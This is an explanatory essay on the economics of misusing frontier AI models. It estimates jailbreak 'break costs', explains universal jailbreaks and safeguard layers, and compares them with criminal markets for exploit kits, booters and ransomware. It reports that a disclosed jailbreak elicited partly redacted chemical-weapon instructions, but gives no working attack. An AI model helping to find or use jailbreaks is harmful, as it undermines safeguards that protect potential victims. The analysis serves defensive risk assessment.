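# How falling attack costs change the misuse risk of frontier AI models

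## What does it cost to misuse a guarded AI model?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, where "general-purpose" means it can do many kinds of work, such as writing, programming and answering scientific questions. The best-known families are Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. Most people use these models over the internet, sending requests to the developer's hosted model through an app or from their own programs. The ability to find faults in a company's software is as useful to a thief as to the company's engineers, and much of chemistry and biology can also be used for both harmful and legitimate purposes. Developers therefore add safeguards to their strongest models, which are measures that stop a model from helping with harm.

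*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a plausible set of safeguards for an imaginary developer. Refusal training teaches the model to turn down dangerous requests. Classifiers, which are separate and usually smaller AI systems, screen requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Users who keep sending suspicious requests lose their accounts, and identity checks make it hard for them to open new ones. In the worst cases, a staff member reviews the record and reports the user to the authorities. The developer also pays outsiders who report weaknesses and retrains its systems to fix them.

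A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to give help that its safeguards should block. Some jailbreaks get one answer and fail on the next question. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as cyberattack or chemistry. The testing nonprofit FAR.AI compares it to a reusable key in its announcement *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). In the technical report behind that announcement, *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) count a jailbreak as universal if it works on at least three quarters of a domain's test requests, so it may still fail on up to a quarter of them. Clymer and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which the jailbroken model answers as fully as one with no safeguards. Britain's AI Security Institute found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested over two years, though it also found safeguards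 improving, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine a model's output, so anyone can download these open-weight models and run them without supervision. Requests to a private copy never pass through the developer's classifiers or account checks, and the owner of the copy can train the refusals away. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) judge that the safeguards on open-weight models are much easier to remove than those on closed models, and note that nobody can recall weights after release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international problem for the same reasons. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated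 that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. The cost of getting past a closed model's safeguards therefore matters most to attackers who need the newest capabilities.

### The parts of the attack cost

The attack cost is everything it takes for an attacker to cause a harm: money, time, skill and the risk of being caught. The break cost is the part that goes to finding and confirming a working jailbreak. Timm and colleagues estimate it roughly as the price of one attempt, times the number of candidate jailbreaks the attacker tries, times the number of attempts per candidate. A good share of the attempts go to confirmation, because a jailbreak that works once may have worked by luck. In their calculation, the attacker tries each candidate on 8 requests and the promising ones on about 100 more. Their estimates for four frontier models range from $58 to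 more than $14,200 and assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software for generating candidates.

An attacker also needs an account, which costs little where the developer asks only for an email address and more where it checks identities. Running the model costs money, either in the developer's fees or in hardware for a private copy. The attacker must then carry out the harm itself, which for a thief means finding victims, getting into their systems and staying there long enough to take something.

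Outsiders tend to overlook the cost of turning access into money. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, an article on the economics of for-profit attacks, uses stolen bank passwords as an example. Banks can reverse most transfers, so the thief needs a "money mule", a person who accepts the transfer and sends the money on in a way that can't be reversed. Each mule lasts for one or two transfers before the payments start to bounce. Mules are scarcer than passwords, which would explain why stolen credentials reportedly sold for fractions of a penny per dollar in the account. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, has probably made this step cheaper for the gangs that use it, because victims send them cryptocurrency directly.

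The last part is the expected loss from a ban or an arrest, which is the chance of each multiplied by what the attacker would lose. Clymer and colleagues convert bans into time. One team of testers attacks the safeguards without losing accounts, but time is added to its total whenever a real user would have been banned. A separate team determines how much time to add by trying to get around the identity checks. The expected loss from arrest is harder to estimate, and is larger for a person with a career and a fixed address than for one beyond the reach of the police.

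### When an attack pays

A profit-seeking attacker acts when

chance of success × gain > break cost + account + running the model + carrying out the harm + turning it into money + expected cost of a ban or arrest.

The left-hand side is an average over all attempts, including failures, so the condition is stricter than it looks. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of guessing a bank password from the name of the customer's dog. The trick may open an occasional account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth. Many attacks that work in a demonstration fail this condition, which helps explain why most internet users escape harm in a given year despite careless habits.

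The condition also shows how much a cheaper jailbreak can change. The figures in this example are invented.

| Part of the attack cost | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and confirming a jailbreak | $1,000 | $50 |
| Account | $100 | $100 |
| Running the model | $200 | $200 |
| Carrying out the harm | $900 | $900 |
| Turning it into money | $500 | $500 |
| Expected cost of a ban or arrest | $300 | $300 |
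| Total | $3,000 | $2,050 |

The cost of the jailbreak falls by 95%, but the total cost of an attack falls by only 32%, from $3,000 to $2,050, because the jailbreak made up only a third of the total. An attacker with a one-in-four chance of stealing $10,000 has an expected gain of $2,500. Before the fall, this attacker would lose $500 on an average attempt and so stays out; afterwards, the average attempt earns $450. An attacker who expects to gain $5,000 was already active, and one who expects $1,900 stays out even if the jailbreak is free. The fall therefore draws in only people whose expected gain is between $2,050 and $3,000. Estimating how many such people exist requires evidence about criminals, which model tests can't provide.

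Reuse can produce the same fall. If one $1,000 jailbreak serves for twenty attacks before it stops working, each attack bears $50 of it.

Attackers who could manage without the model gain from a jailbreak only if it saves them more effort than it takes. Clymer and colleagues build their risk estimate on this trade-off, measured in time. Suppose a novice needs answers to r requests and could make Q requests a day to an unguarded model. The work takes r/Q days. Safeguards add an evasion time E(r), so reaching the same chance of success takes r/Q + E(r) days. With 100 requests at 10 a day and 30 days lost to refusals and bans, the work takes 40 days instead of 10. E(r) grows with every request if each needs its own jailbreak, whereas a universal jailbreak puts most of the delay at the start. The expected annual harm is the number of attempts per year, times the damage from a success, times the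 chance of success averaged over how long people are willing to keep trying. Subtracting the harm expected if the developer had never released the model gives the model's own contribution. Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and it is more useful for showing which quantities matter than for producing a numerical estimate.

Another advantage of measuring in time is that it covers people who are not after money. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking to help with weapons and attack planning. For such a group, there is no stolen money to put on the left-hand side. Its budget, patience and skill limit what it can do, and a lower break cost matters if it brings an attack within those limits.

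### Three meanings of "cheaper"

In *Acting in Self-Defense*, an opinion piece on cybercrime, Williams writes that generative AI has "lowered the cost of sophisticated attacks to almost nothing". Checking this claim requires knowing which cost has fallen, since people use "cheaper attacks" to describe at least three different changes.

Jailbreaks can get cheaper. In the invented example this moves the first row of the table and leaves the rest alone.

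*The Price of Progress* (2025) attributes the falling price of running language models partly to cheaper hardware and partly to more efficient algorithms. The newest abilities can still be expensive. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that recent training methods improve models largely by having them produce longer outputs, which raises the cost of every answer. Epoch AI replies in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls fast. Both can be true, in which case an attacker who is willing to wait can get the same capability for less. The direct effect on the attack cost may still be small: cutting the $200 for running the model to $20 lowers the $3,000 total by 6%. Cheaper use also lowers the break cost indirectly, because the search for a jailbreak consists of paid attempts.

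Attacks can also become cheaper because the model gets better at the work. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, regard this as the main danger of frontier AI in cybersecurity. Their "cost collapse" argument concerns the stages of an attack that used to require scarce experts. Finding a flaw that the software's maker does not know about can take months of research, and this expense has limited complex attacks to well-funded groups. If a model does part of the research, more groups can afford such attacks. They propose to track the change as statisticians track inflation, by pricing the stages of a basket of typical attacks again for each new model.

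A more capable model can attract new attackers even if its safeguards are as strong as before. If the chance of success in the example rises from 25% to 35%, the expected gain becomes $3,500, which covers the original total cost of $3,000, including the full $1,000 for the jailbreak. A developer can therefore make its model harder to break and still face more misuse if capability grows faster than the break cost.

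### Exploits as a precedent

Criminals have faced a similar problem with exploits, which are pieces of code that take advantage of a software flaw. A good exploit takes skilled labour to produce but costs almost nothing to copy, so its maker has reason to use it many times or sell it. This incentive led to exploit kits, rented web services that ran ready-made exploits against the computers of people who visited a page, and these kits left a record of prices. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note the fear that people who find jailbreaks will likewise sell them on a black market when the developer offers no decent channel for reporting them.

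In *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams argue that attackers put off developing new software exploits because each has a large fixed cost. Their model predicts that mass attackers will use only one flaw per version of a program, pick flaws that are easy to exploit, and be slow to adopt new ones. Data on mass attacks supported these predictions. If jailbreak users are equally reluctant to develop new attacks, they will keep using a universal jailbreak until somebody blocks it.

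The two markets differ mainly in how soon that happens. Software runs on other people's machines, so even after its maker publishes a fix, an exploit keeps working on every machine whose owner hasn't installed it. A hosted model runs under its developer's control. The developer can notice a pattern in the requests and change the model or its classifiers for every customer at once, as the hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' paper does every 24 hours. A jailbreak that stops working sooner can be used in fewer attacks, so each attack bears a larger share of the break cost.

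This advantage depends on the developer learning of a jailbreak and fixing it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave believe that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know of it, but found that many offer no official way to report one. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent xAI a universal jailbreak, with screenshots that included partly redacted instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. The advantage disappears for open-weight models. The developer can release a corrected version, but nobody has to adopt it, and an attacker has good reason to keep the old one.

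## What did attackers pay for exploit kits?

The first exploit kit, WebAttacker, appeared in 2006, according to *Exploits as a Service*, a briefing by the security company Trend Micro. Over the next ten years, kits became one of the main ways to infect ordinary people's computers.

An infection began when somebody visited a web page, often on a legitimate site that criminals had broken into. The page sent the visitor's browser through several other pages to a server that ran the kit. The kit checked which browser and plug-ins the visitor had and chose a matching exploit. (Plug-ins were add-ons, such as Java and Flash, that ran small programs or videos inside a page.) If the visitor hadn't updated the vulnerable software, the exploit could install the attacker's malware without another click.

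### How the business worked

In *Manufacturing Compromise* (2012), Grier, Ballard and colleagues studied who did what in these attacks. In the spring of 2012 they gathered more than 10,000 malicious programs and ran them in a sealed test system to identify them. Nearly half came from some 77,000 web addresses that Google had marked as dangerous, and the rest came from a crowd-sourced list of addresses that led to two kits, Blackhole and Phoenix. At least 32 families of malware spread this way. Blackhole accounted for 29% of the addresses from Google.

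The kit's author assembled the exploits and kept them up to date. Other people probably supplied some of them. Allodi (2017), in *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation*, found exploits that sellers first offered individually and that later appeared in kits. At first, authors sold kits as software that buyers had to install on a server. Blackhole's author also rented out servers with the kit already running, and took care of web addresses and new exploits. The web addresses alone were a lot of work, because security companies kept blocking them. Grier and colleagues found that half of the addresses hosting exploits lasted no more than 2.5 hours.

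The renter supplied the malware and the visitors, who could be bought in bulk from other criminals. One service paid website owners $0.80 to $3.00 per thousand visits and sent the visitors on to Blackhole, and a Russian service paid $1.60 per thousand visits from Russia. Some of these middlemen also sold finished infections, where the customer supplied the malware and paid for each computer that installed it.

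At these prices, an infection would have cost roughly 4 to 9 cents. A Blackhole server rented for $500 a month and, judging by screenshots of its control panel, infected 9% to 14% of visitors. A renter who bought 100,000 visits at the prices paid to website owners would have spent $580 to $800 in a month and infected 9,000 to 14,000 computers. The true figure was probably higher, since middlemen took a margin and the cheapest visitors may have been harder to infect. The estimate also leaves out the cost of the malware and of making money from the infected computers.

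Someone renting an exploit kit no longer needed to know how to find a flaw, write an exploit, match it to a victim's browser or keep a server off blocklists. By 2016, according to Recorded Future's *New Kit, Same Player*, customers had to provide only the malware. It is harder to establish whether this brought in people without technical skill than to show that attackers needed to know less.

After Russian police arrested Paunch, who wrote Blackhole, the security firm Group-IB said he had more than 1,000 customers and earned $50,000 a month (KrebsOnSecurity, 2013). That is at most $50 a month per customer, a tenth of the price of a rented server, so many of them were probably past or occasional users.

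### What the kits cost

List prices were higher for kits with newer exploits. A licence for the Phoenix kit cost $400 in 2009 and $2,200 about two years later. Blackhole cost $700 for three months or $1,500 for a year, without hosting. Paunch, who ran Blackhole, acknowledged also running Cool, which had newer exploits and cost $10,000 a month. A researcher known as Kafeine told KrebsOnSecurity that an exploit seemed to appear in Blackhole as soon as people knew it was in Cool. Paunch could therefore charge a few customers a high price for new exploits, then offer the same exploits to many others for less.

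Advertised prices like these come from scattered reports. Allodi collected prices systematically from inside a Russian criminal forum, which he calls RuMarket to protect his anonymity. Its administrators checked newcomers' records on other hacking forums, so he spent about six months building a credible identity. Membership gave him access to the forum's past advertisements and discussions. His data run from July 2010 to April 2017. He searched for advertisements that named a specific flaw by its standard catalogue number, read about 3,000 posts, and excluded sellers whom the forum had banned or reported as cheats. He found 38 packages containing 89 exploits for 57 flaws in software from Microsoft, Adobe and Oracle.

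| Type of package | Number | Price range | Median price | Median number of exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit kit, rented for about three weeks | 6 | $150–$2,000 | $400 | 7 |
| Malware with exploits built in | 6 | $420–$4,000 | $1,250 | 1 |
| Stand-alone exploits | 26 | $100–$8,000 | $3,000 | 1 |

The $400 price of a kit is rent, whereas the $3,000 price of a stand-alone package buys it outright. Someone who rented the median kit continuously would have spent $3,000 after about 22 weeks. Renting was cheaper for a short campaign, and the rent also covered hosting and maintenance, which the buyer of a stand-alone exploit had to arrange separately. Renting also kept the first payment low, which matters to an attacker who doesn't know whether the campaign will make money.

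Kit prices fell during the period, while malware package prices rose. If Allodi's regression uses natural logarithms, kit prices fell by about a quarter each year and malware package prices rose by about half. Stand-alone packages also seemed to get more expensive, but the trend was too weak to distinguish from chance. Allodi concludes that attack tools for ordinary customers were becoming more affordable while prices at the specialised end of the market were rising.

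Allodi's sample had only six kits, and he dropped an unusually cheap one before fitting the trend. The most expensive kits also seem to be missing. No kit in his data cost more than $2,000 for three weeks, whereas Cool cost $10,000 a month and Angler, the leading kit from about 2014 to 2016, cost a few thousand dollars a month according to Palo Alto Networks. The rent for Neutrino, another well-known kit, rose from $450 a month on a shared server around the time of Paunch's arrest to $3,500 by early 2016. So the evidence for falling prices is reasonable for the cheaper kits but poor for the best ones.

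Allodi also found that forum members were still discussing half of the kits more than 500 days after they went on sale, compared with about 220 days for the other packages. Discussion is only a proxy for sales, but kit developers seem to have had well over a year to earn back their development costs.

Allodi also checked which of the exploits the security company Symantec had detected in mass attacks. In his fullest model, exploits in a package that was twice as expensive had roughly half the odds of appearing in such attacks, a link he treats as a correlation. Lower prices may bring in more attackers, but there are other possible explanations. For example, a seller may charge more for an exploit that suits a few careful buyers, whose attacks on chosen targets would be missing from Symantec's data on mass attacks. The estimate also depends on very few exploits that Symantec had not detected,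 only 12 of the 78 in the analysis.

### Why a kit could be cheap

A kit's main expense was nearly the same for one customer as for a hundred. *Neutrino Exploit Kit Reportedly Put Up for Sale by Its Author*, a Softpedia article, reports that Neutrino's servers and web addresses cost about $3,000 a month and that it had between 66 and 132 customers. Each customer's share of the running costs was $23 to $45, compared with a rent of $450. The figures come from a self-described researcher whom some of Softpedia's readers distrusted, and the customer numbers seem to be his estimate of the kit's monthly profit divided by the rent. Even if he was wrong by a factor of three, the rent would have covered the running costs.

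*The Malware as a Service Industry* (2016), by the security company Check Point, provides firmer evidence that attackers shared a kit. Check Point found 15 attackers using the Nuclear kit at the same time, and the kit spread more than 110,000 samples of one kind of ransomware in a single month. Check Point says renting was popular because security had improved, and building a kit that could get past several layers of protection was too much work for most people acting alone. Defences had raised the cost of building a kit, but many renters shared that cost, so each paid only a small part of it.

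The Lurk gang, which was accused of stealing more than $45 million from Russian banks and companies, built Angler to deliver its own malware, according to Kaspersky's *Angler by Lurk* (2016). The gang kept Angler to itself until 2013, when it began renting it to others. Kaspersky, which had followed the gang for years, suggests that stealing through banking software had become harder and that the gang needed another way to pay its staff. The banks' defences may therefore have helped make a powerful tool available to other groups, which used it against victims around the world.

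Exploit authors also saved money by reusing exploits. The 89 exploits in Allodi's data covered only 57 flaws, so more than a third were repeats. When a kit introduced an exploit that was new to the forum, the flaw had typically been public for 294 days, compared with 75 days for a stand-alone exploit. Adding more exploits to a package didn't noticeably raise its price. These patterns fit the work-averse attacker model, in which mass attackers are slow to adopt new exploits.

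### How an exploit loses value

The most expensive exploits are for zero-day flaws, which the software's maker has not yet fixed and often doesn't know about. Their price falls once a patch reduces the number of computers they work on.

Fuentes and Ding tracked prices on criminal forums through 2019 and 2020 for Trend Micro's *The Rise and Imminent Fall of the N-Day Exploit Market*. In February 2020 a seller asked $20,000 for a zero-day exploit against Zyxel storage devices. Zyxel released a patch about two weeks later, and in May another seller advertised an exploit for the same flaw at $10,000. In August a would-be buyer offered up to $2,000. Fuentes and Ding describe this as a 90% fall in six months, but the last figure is a bid and the other two are asking prices, so the actual selling price may have fallen less.

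Prices kept falling for exploits of publicly known flaws. A Windows exploit fell from $10,000 in December 2018 to $5,000 two months later, and one for the online-shop software Magento fell from $10,000 to $8,000 in a month and then to $7,000. At the low end, one seller offered exploits for old versions of Excel, Internet Explorer and Windows at $15 each. Sellers also bundled old exploits to get a better price, and some charged $60 to $2,000 a month for tools that put such exploits into documents.

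*Dark Deals* (Pavlovskaia and Belousov, 2024) found a similar gap in 414 advertisements that Kaspersky collected between January 2023 and May 2024. The comparison is clearest for exploits that give an intruder fuller control of a Windows computer, for which sellers typically asked $60,000 to $250,000 if the flaw was a zero-day and $500 to $10,000 if it was already public.

These are asking prices in a market full of fraud. A seller can't prove that an exploit works without giving part of it away, so many buyers insist on a middleman who holds the money until the seller delivers. Some of the advertised exploits probably never worked. The two price ranges are so far apart that even a good deal of exaggeration wouldn't account for the difference, but the individual figures aren't very reliable.

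Pavlovskaia and Belousov also found that sellers charge more for an exclusive sale. The software maker is more likely to notice an exploit that many people use, and the patch then reduces its value for everyone who bought it. Sharing an exploit divides the cost of development among more attackers, but it can also shorten the exploit's useful life. Kits avoided much of this problem by using flaws that were already public.

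How fast an exploit loses value depends on how quickly people stop running the vulnerable software. Allodi estimated that a stand-alone Java exploit lost about 60% of its price when its age doubled, while stand-alone exploits for Microsoft and Adobe software lost hardly any. The estimate included only five Java exploits, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The slow decline for Microsoft and Adobe exploits makes sense if many computers stayed unpatched. Fuentes and Ding cite an estimate that organisations take about 50 days to patch a critical flaw, and some take years. In June 2021, more than 650,000 devices were still vulnerable to the WannaCry ransomware, four years after Microsoft had released the patch.

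An old exploit can reach more attackers as its price approaches zero. Jailbreaks for open-weight models are more likely than those for hosted models to spread this way long after they are discovered.

### Why the kit market shrank

Arrests could remove a leading kit within weeks. Police caught Paunch and about a dozen associates in October 2013, and use of Blackhole then plummeted, according to SecurityWeek. Grier and colleagues had written that many kits could replace any one that disappeared, and Blackhole's customers did find other suppliers. By late 2015, the market was growing quickly. Encounters with kits rose by more than a third between the third and fourth quarters, according to Microsoft figures in Help Net Security's *Exploit kits are the greatest danger for Windows users*.

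Angler was the dominant kit by then. It infected around 100,000 computers a month in early 2016, according to a Microsoft post that Vulners republished. Biasini, of the security group Talos, estimated that its users made about $60 million a year from ransomware alone.

Then the market lost three leading kits in a few months. Nuclear disappeared shortly after Talos and Check Point published research on it. Russian police arrested members of the Lurk gang, and Angler vanished within a week of the news. Paganini (2016) reported in *Exploit kit traffic drops by 96% since April, what is happening?* that traffic to exploit kits had fallen by about 96% between early April and late June. Neutrino picked up many of Angler's customers, but in September its author told a contact that he would not accept new rentals or extensions. Softpedia's *Is Neutrino shutting down or going private?* left open the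 possibility that he had kept it for a private client.

While Angler was fading, Neutrino's author reportedly doubled the rent from $3,500 to $7,000 a month. Check Point, Trend Micro and The Register (2016) all give these figures, but they are not three independent confirmations, because Trend Micro cites Kafeine's blog and Check Point's account also draws on him. The report is still plausible, because customers who had lost their supplier had few good alternatives. The reported increase suggests that the immediate problem was a shortage of kits and that demand was still strong.

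If the shortage had been the only problem, high rents should have attracted new suppliers, as they apparently did after Paunch's arrest. New kits did appear, but at lower prices. *The Disdain exploit kit appears in the threat landscape* (Paganini, 2017) reports that in August 2017 the Nebula kit rented for $2,000 a month and a newcomer, Disdain, for $1,400. Disdain's price is weak evidence because at least one large forum had banned its seller as a cheat. Either kit may also have been worse than Neutrino. Even so, falling rents in a market with few strong suppliers suggest that exploit kits had become less useful to their customers.

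The likely reason is that browsers and plug-ins had become harder to attack. Paganini blamed the decline on the difficulty of finding exploitable flaws in modern browsers, though he gave no data. Allodi's figures from an earlier period partly support this. Java had been the forum's most popular target, but new Java exploits became rare after 2013, when browsers began blocking plug-ins and Oracle tightened Java's default settings. Criminals kept using the kits because they could target other software instead. By 2016 the kits' most common target was Flash, which was installed on more than a billion devices. The business became fragile only as the remaining targets also became harder to attack.

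Criminals could also buy access to networks that somebody else had already broken into. Fuentes and Ding describe a growing trade in such access, with prices usually starting above $1,000. One seller offered entry to a French bank for $1,200. For a gang that wants to hold a company to ransom, this is a better purchase than a month of attacks on random web users. The trade in access could explain part of the later decline in the exploit trade, but Fuentes and Ding's evidence comes from 2019 and 2020, well after the kits' collapse.

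Arrests best explain when the market collapsed, and hardening best explains why it didn't recover as it had after 2013. Both times, the police removed the leading kit and customers moved to its rivals, but only Blackhole had a successor of comparable strength. The higher rent probably resulted from the shortage and did little to cause the decline, since Neutrino's author left the rental market three months later. The case for hardening would be stronger with yearly data on the share of visitors that kits infected. Blackhole infected 9% to 14% in 2012, but there is no comparable figure for the kits of 2017, so the main evidence is that new suppliers failed to restore the market.

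## Did cheap tools bring unskilled people into cybercrime?

The prices of exploit kits don't show how much their renters knew about computers. Better evidence exists about the customers of "booters", websites that sell distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks. These attacks flood a website or internet connection with unwanted traffic until it slows down or stops working.

### Attacks for a few dollars a month

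Booters have existed since at least 2005, according to *Stress Testing the Booters* (2015). Customers subscribe and choose a victim through a simple web form. Basic subscriptions cost a few dollars and unlimited use costs about $20 a month, according to *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025). A typical attack lasts five to ten minutes. It is often too weak to bring down a major site, but it can cut off a household or an unprotected server. That is enough for somebody who is losing an online game or wants to disrupt an online exam at school.

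Launching such an attack used to take more effort. *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, by Collier, Clayton and colleagues, describes early DDoS attacks as a form of protest in which many volunteers pointed their own computers at the same target. Small groups later used botnets, networks of infected computers under one person's control. Booters then sold DDoS attacks to gamers who lacked the skill to run a botnet or didn't want the risk.

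Leaked customer databases and researchers' test purchases indicate that booters carry out hundreds of thousands of attacks a year. A network of decoy servers run from Cambridge recorded 4.6 million attacks between July 2021 and June 2023, all of a type that booters commonly use, although other attackers use it too.

Police believe that most booter customers are minors, and many customers wrongly think the service is legal. When police seized the largest booters in December 2022 and May 2023, they redirected visitors to a page that Vu and colleagues ran. Only 2.28% of the 2.7 million visits came through a public proxy, which hides the visitor's address, and none came through the anonymity network Tor. By comparison, over 60% of transactions with services that disguise the origin of cryptocurrency come through such channels. People who take no precautions when visiting an illegal service probably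 don't have much technical skill.

Some of these visitors were surely journalists or curious browsers, and nearly a third of the visits came from bots. Visitors with a proxy made fewer than 4% of the human visits, even if all of them were human. About 15% of visitors used Firefox, compared with 3% of people worldwide, so they weren't typical internet users. They may have been more interested in computers than most people but still unable to build an attack themselves.

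Selling attacks also became easier, because small booters can rent their attack capacity from larger ones. Ten suppliers handled 97% of the automated requests the researchers saw. Many booter operators had started out as customers.

Booters are strong evidence that a cheap service can attract unskilled people. They are weaker evidence about the effect of falling prices, because nobody seems to have recorded how customer numbers changed with price. Booters also did nearly all of the work for their customers, which may have attracted them more than the price did.

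### Sharing the ransom

Ransomware developers recruit attackers through "ransomware-as-a-service", charging them little upfront. The developers maintain the malware, the payment system and a site for publishing stolen files, while partners called affiliates break into victims' networks and negotiate the ransom. Williams writes that affiliates can join in minutes and typically keep 70% of the money. He describes developers who run 24-hour support desks and offer live chat to help victims buy cryptocurrency. He says starting a criminal business of this kind often costs less than $500.

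These are round figures from an opinion column, and the $500 can't be the whole cost. An affiliate who keeps 70% of a $10,000 ransom earns $7,000. If an attempt cost only $500, an affiliate would break even with one success in 14 attempts, and almost anybody could make money. But the affiliate still has to get into an organisation's network and find files the organisation can't do without. Buying access from another criminal solves part of this problem but adds to the cost.

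Affiliate schemes have therefore probably helped people who could break into a network but couldn't write ransomware or collect a ransom safely. There is less reason to think they helped complete beginners. Developers who are paid a share of the ransom also have reason to be choosy about affiliates, since an incompetent one brings in no money and may attract the police.

### What newcomers could buy

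A beginner might instead have tried to buy the parts of an attack separately. In *Plug and Prey?*, van Wegberg, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues (2018) examined which parts were for sale on eight anonymous markets that operated between 2011 and 2017, from the original Silk Road to AlphaBay. They worked out what a criminal would need for each of eight common businesses, such as ransomware and card fraud, then used a classifier to sort 44,000 listings into categories. Buyers could leave feedback only after a purchase, so the amount of feedback gave a minimum number of sales.

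| What criminals could buy | Listings | Total sales | Median price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen card details and other means of getting cash | 12,125 | $7,864,318 | $14.85 |
| Websites, private connections and hacked servers | 664 | $286,405 | $8.72 |
| Email lists and spam services | 550 | $97,280 | $7.34 |
| Malware, including ransomware | 310 | $57,598 | $5.45 |
| Botnets | 125 | $46,904 | $14.73 |
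| Exploits | 115 | $17,603 | $5.26 |
| Software for controlling a victim's computer | 105 | $16,070 | $5.41 |

Total sales come to about $8.5 million when phone services, malicious phone apps and web hosting, which the table leaves out, are included. Stolen card details and other means of getting cash made up 93% of that, and everything else sold for about $610,000 over the whole period. The tools were cheap, but few people bought them. Two ransomware programs, Stampado and Philadelphia, were among the best-selling malware, yet the three most popular groups of malware listings together brought in only about $31,000.

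Low prices often reflected low quality. The median exploit on these markets cost about $5, compared with $3,000 for a stand-alone package on RuMarket, the Russian forum that Allodi infiltrated. Van Wegberg and colleagues describe the exploits as run-of-the-mill and expect sellers took rare ones to specialised markets or sold them privately. Some parts weren't for sale. The researchers found no "web injects", which alter a bank's page in the victim's browser, and nobody offering to handle communication with extortion victims.

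Buyers spent $2.6 million on guides to subjects such as scams and ways to make money, more than four times what they spent on all the parts other than the means of getting cash. Buyers evidently had plenty of interest in learning to commit crimes, but a person who buys a guide still has to carry out the crime.

The FBI estimated that ransomware earned more than $1 billion in 2016. That year, the markets' entire trade in criminal parts came to about $2 million. Van Wegberg and colleagues reason that if outsiders could earn such profits just by buying the parts, many more would have bought them, and sales would have grown quickly. They conclude that important parts of these businesses were still hard to buy.

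The low sales are good evidence that few newcomers were assembling attacks from parts bought on these markets. But the data mostly exclude affiliate schemes, subscriptions and listings in other languages, so they don't measure how many people joined a ransomware gang's affiliate scheme or subscribed to a booter.

### Why good tools are hard to buy

Criminals who buy from strangers often get cheated. In the early online trade in stolen cards, sellers in open chat rooms asked as little as 50 cents for a card that might be worth $2,000. In *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver*, Herley and Florêncio explain these low prices with a theory that the economist George Akerlof developed using the example of used cars.

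Suppose the quality of a good is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Sellers accept any price above their good's quality, and buyers would pay up to 1.5 times the quality. If buyers could see the quality, every item would sell. If they can't, then at a price p only sellers whose goods have a quality below p will sell. The average quality on offer is p/2, so buyers will pay at most 1.5 × p/2 = 0.75p. This is less than p at any price, so nobody buys anything.

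Buyers in the chat rooms had less protection than used-car buyers, who can at least inspect the car and complain to a court. A seller could take the money, deliver nothing and return under another name. Criminals call such sellers "rippers". Herley and Florêncio illustrate how common rippers might be with an example in which a genuine card is worth $35 on average, after banks have blocked most of the fraud, and cards sell for $3.50. A buyer who wants to double their money must get back $7 for every card bought, so only one card in five has to be genuine. Rippers could therefore make 80% of the sales without driving this buyer away. The 80% depends on the assumed values, and none of the studies available to Herley and Florêncio had observed a completed sale.

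Criminals who work in gangs or deal repeatedly with the same partners avoid most of these losses, so Herley and Florêncio expect them to keep the good tools and most of the profits. Beginners have to trade in the open markets, where they mainly find rippers and goods that are easy to steal but hard to turn into money.

Later markets reduced cheating with customer reviews and by holding the buyer's payment until delivery. *Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk* (Allodi, 2018) reports that anybody could register on RuMarket until 2013. After a prominent member was arrested, the administrators expelled inactive users and began to admit only people with a trusted member's recommendation or a reputation among Russian hackers. Renting a kit involved a longer relationship than buying a single exploit, so only well-established sellers could offer one. These measures made it safer to buy good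 tools but harder for a beginner to reach the people selling them.

Poor prospects don't necessarily keep beginners away. Herley and Florêncio compare them to low-level drug dealers, who accept bad pay and high risk for a small chance of becoming rich. They blame exaggerated reports of criminal profits for attracting beginners. An attacker who overestimates the gain may go ahead even though the attack loses money on average.

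Unsuccessful attackers can still do damage. In one spam campaign, 350 million emails led to 28 sales and $2,731.88 in revenue, but other people had to deliver, filter and delete them. An unskilled fraudster who gets one password per million emails creates about as much of this work as a skilled one who gets a hundred. Cheap tools can therefore increase the harm from unskilled people even if hardly any of them make a profit.

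### Somebody has to do the work

Some tools are free, but unskilled people still can't use them without help. Zeus, a program that stole bank logins from infected computers, appeared in 2007 and originally cost several thousand dollars. After its source code leaked, there was no longer a market for the program itself. But each user still had to adapt Zeus to a particular bank's website and find a way to infect victims. As Collier and colleagues recount, sellers began charging a monthly fee to set up and maintain the program for people who couldn't do it themselves.

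Collier and colleagues interviewed people who ran booters and searched the archives of criminal forums. They found that most of the work was dull. Operators rented and configured servers, moved to a new host when the old one banned them, and helped customers who couldn't make a payment or understand the website. The largest booters needed dozens of servers. Few competent people were willing to maintain them, and when one left, a booter could quickly lose its reputation and customers.

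The researchers conclude that cybercrime has generally reached a large scale only where criminals rented out shared equipment as a service. They drew on three case studies and eleven interviews, which isn't enough to establish how often poorly maintained services succeed. Their conclusion fits the history of Zeus, though, and explains how booter customers could manage without technical knowledge.

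Unskilled people also found jobs in these businesses. Forum moderators, for example, often worked for free or for about $20 a month. Such jobs rarely lead to more advanced crime, according to *Cybercrime is (still) (often) boring*, a Light Blue Touchpaper blog post about the Cambridge group's later study. Support staff and administrators learn few advanced skills, and most eventually burn out. Some booter customers become operators, but running a booter is mainly administration and customer service.

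### Why attackers keep using old exploits

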